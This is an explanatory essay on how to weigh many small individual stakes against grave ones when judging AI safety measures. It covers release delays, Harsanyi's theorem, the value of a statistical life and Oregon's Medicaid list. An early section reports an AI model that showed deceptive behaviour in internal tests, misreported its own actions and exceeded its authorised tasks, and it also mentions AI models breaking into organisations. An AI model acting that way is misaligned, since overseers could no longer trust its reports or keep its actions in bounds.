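# Weighing many small individual stakes for and against AI safety measures

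## What has to be weighed, with a worked case

In moral philosophy, aggregation means adding up what different people gain and lose in order to decide what to do. Public bodies do this constantly. A lower speed limit adds a few minutes to every driver's journey and saves a few lives, so whoever sets the limit has to judge how many minutes a life is worth. Philosophers disagree about whether such sums are legitimate and which losses they may include.

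AI safety measures raise the question unusually starkly. A safety measure is any step that lowers the chance of serious harm from an AI system but takes money or time, or makes the system less useful. For example, a company may test a model for longer before releasing it, a legislature may require such tests, or a developer may restrict a feature that criminals could misuse. Because popular AI systems have so many users, the burden on each tends to be small, such as a few weeks' wait or a refused request. The benefit to each person also tends to be small, because the accident or attack in question is improbable and, even if it happened, any given person would probably escape it.

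### Three measures from 2026

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced that it had shelved its plan to release a model named GPT-6.1 Astra that October. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), it did so because, in internal tests, the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, sometimes misreported its own actions, and tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to do without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" and that anything to do with safety involves a trade-off.

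The people on the other side of that trade-off were mostly paying customers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for the preceding model, lists its intended users as all subscribers to ChatGPT's Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans, and developers who build on OpenAI's models. A count of the people affected by the delay would therefore start with the subscribers to those plans, who are fewer than all ChatGPT users. They could still use GPT-6 Astra, and on 17 November, seven weeks after the announcement, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reported OpenAI's own measure of the improvement, which was 5.2 points over GPT-6 Astra on a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have brought even half of that improvement, going without it for a few weeks was a small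 but real loss for each subscriber.

OpenAI tightened its default limits on risky cybersecurity requests as a safety measure when it released GPT-6.2 Astra. In the company's tests on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, the model ran code of its choosing in 53.5% of attempts, against 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). OpenAI conceded that the limits hinder some legitimate research into software flaws, and that the new model is less useful than the old one even for permitted security work. Most subscribers will never notice the limits, but they may affect people who look for such flaws for a living every day.

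Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, intervened much earlier in the life of a model. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining, the first stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Current Claude models stay available, as Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, pointed out, so the number of users who lose anything they have today is zero. What they lose is the earlier arrival of a model that nobody has yet used. The company itself has more to lose. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* carried Amodei's argument that six weeks is a substantial delay when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. (Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, so investors do not seem to have minded much.)

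### Small and grave stakes on both sides

A *stake* is what one individual stands to gain or lose from a decision, including how much and how probably. Stakes are *diffuse* when they are small for each of many people and *concentrated* when they are grave for a few. Safety measures don't always involve the choice most people find easy, between diffuse losses of convenience and concentrated losses of life.

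The case for delay has a diffuse part, which is a slightly lower chance for everyone of falling victim to an attack or an accident. It also has a concentrated part, because the organisations that AI systems have already broken into bore all of the harm themselves. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that during 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an AI startup, Claude broke into three organisations that Anthropic declined to identify, and Google's Gemini broke into three companies.

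The case against delay also includes both small and grave stakes. Subscribers each lose a little by waiting, but some people may lose far more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived only a few years later, and he expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, and if a month's delay in a model delays a cure by a month, the patients who die in that month have as grave a stake as anyone. Both assumptions are open to doubt. The first is a forecast by a man whose company sells the technology, and the second requires that nothing else, such as clinical trials, determines when a cure arrives. Still, nobody can rule out such patients in advance, and a list of stakes that omits them may understate the harm of delay.

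Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, imagines a philanthropist named Arthur who can fund either AI security research or treatment for ten patients who will otherwise certainly die. The research would halve the one-in-a-million risk of a fatal AI catastrophe faced by a country of 100 million people. It saves fifty people in expectation (100 million times one in two million), while the treatment saves about ten. But each patient gains almost a whole life, while each of the 100 million gains a one-in-two-million improvement in the odds. Someone who refuses to add up small stakes will therefore probably oppose funding the research. The same refusal would favor a safety measure that was certain to save one person and whose only drawback was a slight inconvenience to each user.

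### Claims, chances and outcomes

A *claim* is the moral reason that one individual's stake gives for or against an option. On Curran's account, a person has a claim when her well-being would be higher or lower under one of the options, and the claim is stronger the more her well-being depends on the choice. A claim against an option is also called a *complaint*. Claims compete when no option satisfies them all. For example, a subscriber's claim to have the new model today competes with a neighbour's claim to safety from it. *Moral weight* is how strongly a stake, or a group of stakes, counts in the decision. It differs from size in dollars or hours, and much of the disagreement about aggregation is about how to get from size to weight.

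When the stakes are risks, a claim's strength depends on whether it is judged *ex ante* or *ex post*. Ex ante judgments consider each person's prospects before the outcome is known, while ex post judgments consider the harms that people would suffer in the possible outcomes, whoever they turn out to be. Curran distinguishes the two by how they list people. An ex ante list identifies them in a way that does not depend on what happens, such as by name, while an ex post list identifies them by their fates, such as "the person who would die if not treated".

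*Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis 2024) discusses a standard example in which a vaccine protects 100 million children against a serious but nonfatal disease and gives each child a one-in-a-million risk of death. If the disease is bad enough, the vaccine is in every child's interest ex ante, but ex post about a hundred children will die from the vaccine. Those deaths have to be weighed even though nobody can yet say which children will die.

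Those hundred deaths are nearly certain because the example involves many children whose risks are *independent*, meaning that they strike each child separately. *Correlated* risks strike many people together or nobody. In another of Francis's examples, eight million New Yorkers face a one-in-ten-thousand chance that all of them will die. The expected number of deaths is eight hundred, but either all eight million will die or, far more probably, none will. If instead a lottery picked exactly eight hundred of them to die, each New Yorker would face the same risk and the expected toll would be the same. The two situations therefore look identical ex ante to everyone in them, but they differ greatly ex post, because the lottery is certain to kill eight hundred people while the correlated risk will probably kill nobody.

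AI can create both kinds of risk. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice harms its users one at a time. An attack with an AI-designed pathogen might never happen, but it would harm a great many people at once.

### Three views about adding stakes up

Views about how to combine claims fall into three families. According to *full aggregation*, stakes of any size can be added, so enough trivial losses outweigh a death. According to *no aggregation*, claims are compared only one to one, and the strongest claim decides, however many people are on the other side. According to *limited aggregation*, often called partial aggregation, many lesser harms can together outweigh a somewhat graver one, but no number of trivial harms can outweigh a grave one. On this view, a claim counts toward the sum only if it is *relevant*, meaning strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim.

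In one of Francis's examples, somebody can prevent either a million people from each breaking a left leg or one person from breaking both legs. The no-aggregation view favours the one person, who has the strongest individual claim. Most people find that absurd, and both full and limited aggregation favour the million.

Philosophers usually separate full aggregation from the other two with a case from T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), known as the Transmitter Room. Equipment at a television station has fallen on Jones's arm. His hand is crushed, and he is getting extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him only by turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes, and a great many people are watching a World Cup match with an hour left. His injury will not get worse if the rescuers wait, but the shocks will continue. Scanlon answers that they should free him at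 once, however many people are watching. Full aggregation implies that, with enough viewers, the rescuers should let Jones suffer until the match ends.

Curran uses a deadlier variant in which a bystander can either stop a train, making all its passengers late, or let it run over an unconscious man on the track. She stipulates that nobody on the train suffers anything worse than lateness, a condition that readers of such cases tend to forget. In reality, with enough passengers, some would be on their way to urgent medical care, and the example would then involve deaths on both sides.

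Curran also points out that someone who would stop the train can explain the verdict in two ways. One is that no amount of lateness is ever worse than a death, so stopping the train has the better outcome. The other is that enough lateness might make the outcome of stopping worse overall, but the bystander must stop the train anyway, because what one ought to do isn't always what has the best outcome. Curran thinks the first explanation is implausible and works with the second.

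The intuition rests on the *separateness of persons*, a principle that Curran traces to John Rawls and Robert Nozick. Each person has one life, and nobody experiences the sum of many people's losses. If a million viewers each miss fifteen minutes of football, no one misses 250,000 hours of it. Jones, however, feels all of his pain. Opponents of full aggregation infer that the viewers have a million weak complaints, none of them strong enough to set against his.

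It is hard to deny that nobody feels the total, but less clear that this rules out adding. A defender of full aggregation can accept the premise and still maintain that two people's headaches are worse than one person's, which is all that adding requires. The separateness of persons explains why someone might resist the sum in the Transmitter Room, but it does not by itself prove that the sum is illegitimate. A blanket ban on adding would also lead back to the case of the single person with two broken legs.

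### The release-delay case

People make real safety decisions without reliable numbers. Nobody knows how much safer OpenAI's users are because they went without GPT-6.1 Astra, or what the wait was worth to them. The following case is invented so that the facts stay fixed while the method of weighing changes, which makes it easier to see what each method does.

A country has 300 million residents, of whom 200 million use an AI assistant. The developer can release a new version now or test it for one more month. The extra month costs each user convenience worth $2. It also lowers the chance of an AI-assisted attack that would kill 300,000 residents at random, from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000.

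| | Release now | Test for one more month |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to each of the 200 million users | none | $2 |
| Chance of the attack | 2 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Deaths if the attack happens | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Each resident's risk of dying in it | 2 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million |
| Expected deaths | 60 | 30 |

The last two rows follow from the ones above them. The attack would kill one resident in a thousand, so a resident's risk of death is a thousandth of the chance of the attack, and the month of testing lowers it by 1 in 10 million. Across 300 million residents, that prevents 30 deaths in expectation. As with the New Yorkers, 30 is an average that no actual outcome matches. Out of ten thousand countries in this position, about two would suffer the attack if all of them released at once, and about one if all of them waited. Waiting would therefore spare about one country,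 and the rest would have delayed for a month without benefit.

As in the Transmitter Room, a very large number of people each give up something trivial. But Jones is a known man in certain pain, whereas here no one can name a resident who will die if the developer releases now, and very probably none will. Jones and the viewers are also different people, while each of the 200 million users both pays the $2 and gets the extra safety. The other 100 million residents get the extra safety without paying.

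The same month can be accurately described in several ways. Ex ante, each person in the country has at most $2 or a one-in-ten-million chance of death at stake. Ex post, there is a remote possibility that 300,000 people die whom the testing would have saved. In total, the month costs $400 million and prevents 30 expected deaths. Economists usually compare these totals using the *value of a statistical life*, the total that many people would pay for small risk reductions that together are expected to prevent one death.

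## Listing the stakes and measuring the small ones

Weighing a safety measure begins with listing what it changes for each person, compared with a baseline of what would happen without it. In the release-delay case, the baseline is that the developer releases the new version now, and each entry records how another month of testing would affect someone.

The choice of baseline can determine who seems to be harmed at all. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines harm as a shortfall below a default level of well-being. In one example, a patient can stay on a medication that keeps him stable or have an operation that will either cure or kill him. Full health scores 1, life on the medication 0.5 and death 0. If the default is full health, staying on the medication harms him by 0.5, and the operation does less expected harm if its chance of killing him is below a half. But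 if he has got used to the medication and the default is 0.5, staying on it does not harm him, and the operation is more harmful however small its chance of killing him.

The same shift can happen with AI users. A month's delay harms none of them if the default is the assistant they have today, because it only postpones an improvement, but everyone who waits loses $2 if the default is the new version. Recording the difference between the two options for each person, without calling it a "harm", is safer because the $2 then appears whichever option people regard as normal.

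The next step is to enter everyone affected, with the size and probability of each stake. In the release-delay case two groups are enough.

| | Number of people | Certain loss from waiting | Fall in risk of death from waiting | Expected deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 200 million | $2 each | 1 in 10 million each | 20 |
| Other residents | 100 million | none | 1 in 10 million each | 10 |

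Two thirds of the deaths the measure is expected to prevent are among users, who also bear its burden. Listing "users" and "potential victims" in separate columns would hide this overlap and make the choice look like a conflict between two groups. Most people in the country would both bear the burden and gain a very slightly better chance of survival, so whether the measure is good for them depends on how much they would give up for that gain.

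A real list would also include the developer's shareholders, the businesses that build on the model, and patients who have a small chance of getting a cure sooner.

### Three kinds of small stake

People often confuse three kinds of small stake. In a *certain trivial loss*, the person is sure to lose something, but only a little, as with the $2. In a *small chance of a grave loss*, the loss is serious but unlikely, as with the one-in-ten-million chance of dying in the attack. A *small contribution* is one person's act that adds very little to a harm many people cause together. For example, one AI-written comment sent to a public consultation does no noticeable damage, but ten million of them may make the consultation useless.

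Adding more people has a different effect in each case. However many users lose $2, nobody ends up more than $2 worse off. When more people run a small risk of death, more of them die on average. When many people each contribute slightly to a harm, the victims may be certain to suffer severely even though nobody noticed any single contribution.

A small contribution also differs from the others because it describes what a person does. The stake belongs to the victim, and it may be large.

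### Harms that many people cause together

Derek Parfit gave the standard example, the Harmless Torturers, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). At first, a thousand torturers each have one victim, and each turns the switch on his victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn makes a perceptible difference, but by the end the victim is in severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse.

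Parfit thought the torturers still act wrongly, and offered two explanations. An act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. Or someone's pain can get worse by an amount too small for her to notice, in which case each torturer causes a great many tiny harms.

Shelly Kagan, in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), tried to explain why such acts are wrong by the expected effect of each one. His argument is easiest to see where harm comes in lumps. Suppose that one act in every 1,000 triggers a harm of 1,000 units, and nobody knows which act it will be. Each person then takes a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing 1,000 units of harm, so the expected harm of each act is 1 unit, the same as if everyone had done one unit of harm directly. Kagan's own example is a butcher who reorders chickens in batches, so that most purchases change nothing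 and an occasional one triggers a new order.

Parfit's torturers don't seem to fit this pattern, because no press of the button has a noticeable effect. Kagan replied that some press must have one. If someone asks a victim after every press how much it hurts, she will report mild pain at the start and severe pain at the end. Her answer has to change after some press, and that press makes a perceptible difference.

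Simple algebra supports him. Let H(k) be a victim's pain after k presses, so that press number k adds H(k) − H(k − 1). When these differences are added up for all 1,000 presses, the middle terms cancel and leave H(1,000) − H(0), the whole harm. The average press therefore adds a thousandth of it. A torturer who doesn't know which press is his should expect to add that much to the pain of each of a thousand victims, which adds up to one person's entire torture, the same amount he inflicted in the bad old days.

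Julia Nefsky objected, in *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011), that there may be no press that makes a difference. "Severe" is a vague word, like "heap". Removing grains one at a time eventually destroys a heap, but no single removal destroys it. Similarly, a victim who has to keep answering will switch from one word to another at some point, even though the pain may feel the same as it did one press earlier. If so, her change of answer does not reveal a trigger, and H(k) may have no exact value in the middle of the series.

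A defender of Kagan can answer that averaging is still possible despite the vagueness. If a victim were asked the question many times at each setting, she would never say "severe" at the start and always say it at the end. The share of "severe" answers would therefore rise from 0% to 100%, by an average of a tenth of a percentage point per press. Someone who sides with Nefsky may object that this tracks her choice of words and not her pain. That seems strained, since people's reports are most of the evidence anyone has about pain.

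Mark Budolfson has raised a more practical difficulty, which applies even to the chicken example. Shops and suppliers keep some slack, so if a butcher routinely throws out unsold birds, one fewer purchase may almost never change his order. The average effect of a purchase stays the same, but a buyer who knows that sales are nowhere near the trigger should expect her own purchase to do far less than average. If her chance of triggering the 1,000 units is one in a million, her expected effect is a thousandth of a unit. Kagan's argument therefore works when people don't know where they stand in the series, but weakens as they find out.

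In later work, Nefsky (2017) argued that an act can help to prevent a harm without making a difference by itself, as long as the harm might still occur partly because too few people act that way. Kahn (2024), in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, builds on this to defend a duty of restraint, which requires people to avoid acts of a kind likely to combine into serious harm soon, where restraint could help to prevent it. But she thinks their main duty is to work towards institutions that prevent such harms reliably and fairly. Her examples include climate change, pollution and excessive financial risk.

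An institution of that sort has an easier problem than a torturer does. A regulator who bans the buttons stops all thousand torturers, so she can compare the severe pain of a thousand people with whatever the torturers lose, without knowing what any one press does. She can still go wrong if she lists the presses instead of the victims, because a thousand presses on a thousand machines make a million negligible entries, while the victims make a thousand grave ones. An AI company that restricts a feature while its competitors keep offering it is much more like a single torturer, so the dispute between Kagan and Nefsky applies to it directly.

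### When society is harmed

Lawyers have faced a similar problem. In *Beyond the individual*, Smuha (2021) distinguishes three types of harm from AI. Individual harm affects an identifiable person, such as a person of colour whom a biased facial recognition system wrongly singles out. Collective harm is the sum of such harms to the members of a group. Societal harm damages an interest of society at large. In the facial recognition example, everyone, including people the system never scans, has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally.

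Her other examples are political advertising that uses personal data to manipulate voters, and officials who rely on AI systems they cannot check. Such harms tend to build up through repetition and become visible late. Smuha names three reasons why individuals rarely go to court to stop them. In the *knowledge gap problem*, people don't know that a system has harmed them. In the *threshold problem*, they know, but each has lost too little to justify a challenge. In the *egocentrism problem*, they consent to the practice because they get something out of it. She recommends borrowing from environmental law, for example by requiring public impact assessments and letting anyone challenge a decision without proving personal harm. In *Collective Societal Risks*, Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) has since raised the related worry that European rules miss the cumulative effects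 of individually lawful AI systems.

According to Smuha, societal harm goes "over and above the sum of individual interests", but her examples don't quite establish this. Each citizen has an interest in equal treatment. If every citizen loses a little by living in a less equal society, the total is still a sum of individual losses, taken over the whole population instead of just the people the system scanned. An election decided by manipulated votes also affects individuals whom nobody manipulated, so the sum includes them too.

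The total harm can also grow faster than the number of acts. One wrong decision by a welfare office hurts one claimant, while ten thousand may also lead other people to think there is no point in applying. The losses still fall on particular people.

A societal harm is more than the sum of harms to individuals only if it can be bad even when nobody's life has gone worse. Suppose officials blindly follow an algorithm and, by luck, every decision it makes is correct. Some people would say the rule of law has still suffered, and they need to list that harm separately. Others should list only the effects on people. Smuha's distinction is useful either way, because an assessor who counts only the people a system handles directly will miss most of those it affects.

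### What people would pay

Economists measure small stakes by finding out what people would pay for them, either from what they buy (*revealed* willingness to pay) or from surveys (*stated* willingness to pay). Kirby Plessas, a technology enthusiast in New England Public Media's *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (2026), spends $40 a month on ChatGPT and Gemini, so together they are worth at least that much to her, but her payments don't show how much more she would pay. People who use a free version pay nothing, but that doesn't mean the assistant is worth nothing to them.

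Surveys can fill that gap. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked representative samples of American adults how much they would have to be paid to give up AI chatbots for a month. The mean answer rose from $98 in July 2025 to $124.50 in March 2026, and the median from $3.40 to $11.40. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* explains why such answers measure *consumer surplus*, the value of a product to its users beyond what they pay for it. Someone who gives up a product also saves its price, so she subtracts that saving from the sum she asks for.

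Multiplying the mean answer by 115 million users gives about $172 billion a year, the total that *What is Generative AI Worth?* reports for 2026. The median answer would give about $16 billion. The mean is the right figure for a total if the people who named very large sums meant them, but it is a poor guide to the typical user's stake, since half of the answers were $11.40 or less.

In an earlier estimate, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), Collis and Brynjolfsson put the American consumer surplus from AI in 2024 at $97 billion, compared with about $7 billion in revenue for OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google. Revenue figures leave out this surplus because it is the part of the value that users don't pay for.

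None of this directly measures the cost of a delay. The survey asks about losing every AI tool, whereas users in the release-delay case keep the assistant they have. The $2 is 1.6% of the mean answer and nearly 18% of the median. The survey does suggest an upper limit, since someone who would give up every AI tool for $11.40 should not need more than that to wait a month for an upgrade.

### How small values go wrong

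Survey answers often vary too little with the size of what is at stake, an error researchers call *insensitivity to scope*. William Desvousges and colleagues (1993) asked people what they would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. Different groups were told that 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds were at risk, and their average answers were $80, $78 and $88 respectively. That makes a bird worth four cents in the first group and less than a twentieth of a cent in the last. People were apparently reporting how much they cared about birds in general. Defenders of such surveys reply that better-designed ones usually find some sensitivity to scope. However, James Hammitt and John Graham (1999) found that answers about small health risks typically rise much less than in proportion to the risk.

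Rounding small risks to zero can do more damage than a bad survey. Beckers and colleagues imagine a manufacturer that must choose a speed for its driverless cars. A trip at the speed limit has a one-in-a-million chance of killing the driver, and driving at 80% of the limit halves that chance. They score a fast trip at 1, a slow trip at 0.9 and a death at minus 1,000,000. With the true probabilities, the slow car has an expected score of about 0.4 and the fast car about 0. If the manufacturer treats both risks as zero, the fast car scores higher, at 1 against 0.9. Over ten million trips, choosing the fast car would kill about ten drivers instead of five.

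Beckers and colleagues use the rounding to model how people behave, and it does that well. They apply it to a puzzle from the philosopher Alastair Norcross, in which five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of death. Most people think this is worse than one certain death if the risk comes from poisonous gas, but hardly anyone minds if it comes from driving to buy headache tablets. On their account, people treat the familiar risk as zero and inflate the frightening one. That explains the two reactions but doesn't justify either, since about five people die in both cases.

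In the release-delay case, a spreadsheet that shows four decimal places displays one in ten million as 0.0000. An analyst who copies that figure and keeps the $2 will compare a cost of $400 million with no benefit. An analyst who dismisses $2 as nothing makes the opposite mistake and compares thirty expected deaths with no cost. Both should multiply before they round. (Whether one may ever ignore very small probabilities on principle is a separate dispute.)

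Double counting causes the opposite error. A user who says that waiting would cost her $2 may already have subtracted what the extra safety is worth to her. If so, an analyst who then adds the safety benefit counts it twice. Listing "damage to democracy" as a societal harm and then listing each citizen's share of it also counts the same harm twice. Subtracting subscription prices from the Stanford survey figures would be double counting too, because those figures are already net of subscription prices.

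### California's rules on automated decisions

An official assessment from California shows what happens to diffuse benefits in practice. The California Privacy Protection Agency wrote rules on automated decisions in a package that also covers cybersecurity audits and risk assessments. The package began to apply on 1 January 2026, according to FPF's *CCPA Regulations Issue Brief* (2025). The final rules apply to businesses that use technology to replace or largely replace human judgment in significant decisions about people, such as hiring. These businesses must tell people in advance, explain on request how the system reached its decision, and in many cases let them opt out.

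The California Privacy Protection Agency followed roughly the procedure described above. Its *Major Regulations Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment Summary* (2024) compares the new rules with a baseline of California without them and with looser and stricter alternatives. The agency expected the rules to cover 52,326 businesses. The full study, *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* by Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024), counts all 39,128,162 residents of the state as affected consumers.

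The California Privacy Protection Agency later narrowed the rules and cut its estimate of their ten-year cost from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion. Part of the drop came from correcting the baseline. Existing law already required businesses to have reasonable security, so the agency decided that all of them, not just some, could complete an audit in 30% fewer hours. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* breaks down the revised estimate.

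| Part of the package | Cost to businesses over ten years | Quantified benefit over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity audits | $3,438 million | $282 billion, jointly with risk assessments |
| Risk assessments | $621 million | counted with the audits |
| Automated decisions | $448 million | none |
| Updates to earlier rules | $328 million | none |

The $282 billion consists entirely of business losses avoided through less cybercrime. It therefore includes no benefit from the rules on automated decisions, although those rules have a dollar cost and bind an estimated 5,233 firms. Behnke and colleagues describe the benefits of these rules only in words. They expect people to face less discrimination, know more about how businesses judge them and have more control over their data. They also expect the wider package to save people time and spare some of them the fear and stress that follow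 identity theft. Most of these gains are diffuse, but someone a biased system would have turned down for a job may have a great deal at stake.

On its 2025 *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* form, the agency described the unquantified benefits as much more significant than the unquantified costs. That may well be true, but the agency offered no measurement to support it. It also listed the costs that businesses will pass on to individuals as unknown. Adding an estimate of those costs to the $4.835 billion would count them twice, because that figure already includes them.

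There is also some reason to doubt the existing figures. The estimated benefits rose from $186 billion to $282 billion while the agency was weakening the rules. One likely reason is that the ten-year period now ends in 2037 instead of 2036, and the agency expects $111 billion of benefits in that last year. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, complained before the revision that the assessment drastically underestimated costs to businesses.

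Even without an estimate of the benefit, the cost figure shows how large the benefit would have to be. Spread over all Californians, the $448 million comes to about $11.44 each over ten years, or $1.14 a year. The rules on automated decisions are worth their cost if the average resident gains more than $1.14 a year from them. A survey could ask people directly, but the California Privacy Protection Agency itself cites research that cognitive biases can make consumers poor assessors of risk, and people asked about a dollar a year may just report how they feel about privacy.

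## Adding every stake to one total

To apply full aggregation, an analyst converts each stake into a common unit, multiplies it by its probability, adds up the results for each option and recommends the option with the best total. Under this method, enough trivial losses can outweigh a death, which many people find repugnant. Defenders of the method have mostly argued that avoiding this conclusion creates worse problems than accepting it.

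### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi published the most influential argument for adding in 1955. His premises concern risky choices and don't mention sums at all:

- Each person ranks risky prospects as expected utility theory requires. Her rankings are complete and transitive, no outcome is so bad that she would refuse even the tiniest risk of it for the sake of a gain (continuity), and whatever two prospects have in common makes no difference to which she prefers (independence).
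- Whoever ranks prospects on society's behalf follows the same rules.
- If everyone is indifferent between two prospects, society is indifferent too. If some people prefer one of them and nobody prefers the other, society prefers it as well.

Harsanyi derived from these assumptions that society's utility W must be a weighted sum of individual utilities, W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ, with every weight positive.

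To see why, suppose option A gives Ann a utility of 10 and Bob 0, option B gives Ann 0 and Bob 10, and option C gives each 5. A coin toss between A and B also gives each an expected utility of 5, so both are indifferent between the toss and C. By the third premise, society is too. By the second premise, society values the toss exactly halfway between A and B, so it must value C halfway between them as well. The same reasoning works for any odds and utilities, so society's valuation must rise in a straight line with each person's utility, as only a weighted sum does.

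The weights are equal only if we add the premise that utilities are comparable between people and everyone's counts the same. With that premise, the repugnant conclusion follows. If an inconvenience lowers one person's utility by e and a death lowers it by D, then more than D/e inconveniences are together worse than one death. Only an infinite D could prevent this, and continuity rules that out.

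Peter Diamond objected to the second premise in 1967. Suppose society is indifferent between giving an indivisible good to Ann and giving it to Bob. The premise implies that tossing a coin for it is no better than handing it to Ann, yet most people think the toss is fairer. A defender can reply that fair treatment is one of the things Ann and Bob receive, so it should be counted in their utilities. Amartya Sen's objection is harder to answer. He doubted that Harsanyi's utilities, which represent how people choose between gambles, also measure how well their lives go. If they don't, the theorem still proves that society should add up these utilities, but the total may not measure well-being.

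### From headaches to deaths

People act on continuity in everyday life. Norcross's drivers, for example, run a tiny risk of death to buy headache tablets. He argued in *Comparing Harms* (1997) that each trip is reasonable, and that it would be strange to approve of each trip but condemn the pattern they make up, in which a few people die and almost all the others get rid of their headaches.

Norcross made the same point about public policy. A national speed limit of 50 miles an hour would save many American lives each year, and the main argument against it is convenience, yet few people think a government does wrong by allowing faster driving. More than convenience is at stake, since fast roads also carry ambulances and keep people in work, but hardly anyone would switch sides if ambulances were exempt. A stronger objection is that a government risks other people's lives, while the driver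 with the headache risks her own, so consent matters.

His other argument is a chain of small steps. One death is less bad than some large number of people becoming paraplegic. One case of paraplegia is less bad than some larger number of people losing a foot, and so on down through broken arms and bouts of flu to mild headaches. If every step holds and "worse than" is transitive, then some number of mild headaches is worse than a death. Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels avoid this conclusion by denying transitivity. Anyone who accepts transitivity but rejects the conclusion has to identify a step at which no number of the lesser harms would outweigh the greater one. Those who refuse to add trivial harms to grave ones try to do this.

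Even someone who accepts the whole chain learns very little about what to do, because that depends on how many headaches it takes to outweigh a death. If the chain has twenty steps and each requires ten times as many victims as the one before, it takes 10²⁰ headaches, which is nearly a billion times the number of people who have ever lived. For headaches among the 200 million users in the release-delay case to outweigh even one death, the average step would have to multiply the number of victims by no more than 2.6. A person could therefore believe in full aggregation and still reject every trade between convenience and death that a real government will ever face.

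### The value of a statistical life

Cost-benefit analysis bases the rate on what the people affected would pay. It adds up what everyone would pay for a measure's benefits and subtracts what the measure costs everyone. The measure passes if the result is positive. For deaths, the rate is the value of a statistical life (VSL). If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death.

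That is the US Department of Transportation's current official figure for analyses with a base year of 2025. The figure was $9.1 million for 2012, and it rises each year with prices and real incomes. Economists derive such values largely from how much more employers have to pay for dangerous work. The figure measures what people pay for small reductions in their risk of death, so it isn't a price at which anyone would agree to die.

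American agencies have sometimes valued some lives more than others. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission decided to value the lives of people under 18 at twice the adult figure, up to about $26 million. According to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*, it withdrew that guidance effective 24 February 2026 and went back to a single value for all ages.

In the release-delay case, another month of testing lowers each resident's risk of death by 1 in 10 million. At a round VSL of $10 million, that is worth $1 per resident, or $300 million in all. The month costs users $400 million, so the measure fails. It prevents 30 expected deaths, so it would break even at a VSL of about $13.3 million ($400 million divided by 30), which lies between two of the official values.

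| Value of a statistical life | Worth to each resident | Total benefit | Benefit minus $400 million cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million (round figure) | $1.00 | $300 million | −$100 million |
| $13.2 million (official, 2023) | $1.32 | $396 million | −$4 million |
| $13.7 million (official, 2024) | $1.37 | $411 million | +$11 million |
| $14.2 million (official, 2025) | $1.42 | $426 million | +$26 million |

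The switch between 2023 and 2024 is less dramatic than it looks, because part of the rise in the VSL is inflation, which would also raise the $2 that a month's convenience is worth. A careful analyst would put both in the same year's dollars first. The table still shows that an honest disagreement of a few per cent over the VSL can change the result. The VSL is uncertain by more than that, because wage studies deal with risks hundreds or thousands of times larger than 1 in 10 million, and analysts assume that willingness to pay shrinks in proportion to the risk.

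The totals also don't show who gains and who loses. At $14.2 million per life, each user still gives up $2 for safety worth $1.42 to her, so users as a group lose $116 million. The measure passes because the 100 million residents who don't use the assistant gain $142 million without paying anything. Cost-benefit analysis allows this under a test that Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939, which a measure passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, even if they never do.

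### Oregon ranks tooth capping above appendectomy

If a life is valued at $10 million, two dollars' worth of convenience for each of 200 million people outweighs thirty expected deaths under full aggregation. Oregon reached a similar result with real patients in 1990, when it wanted to extend Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to more of its residents by covering fewer treatments. A state commission drafted a list of more than 1,600 pairs of conditions and treatments, ranked by cost per unit of benefit. It calculated the benefit by multiplying the improvement in a patient's quality of life, on a scale from 0 to 1, by the number of years the improvement would last.

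Capping a tooth ranked 371st on the list, and removing an inflamed appendix ranked 377th. David Hadorn, a physician who analysed the list in 1991, gave the figures behind both rankings.

| | Cost | Improvement in quality of life | Duration | Cost per quality-adjusted year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tooth capping | $38.10 | 0.08 | 4 years | $119 |
| Appendectomy | $5,744 | 0.97 | 48 years | $123 |

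An appendectomy costs about as much as capping 150 teeth. By the commission's formula, the caps give 150 people a total of 48 quality-adjusted years, while the appendectomy, which treats a condition that is often fatal if untreated, gives one person just under 47.

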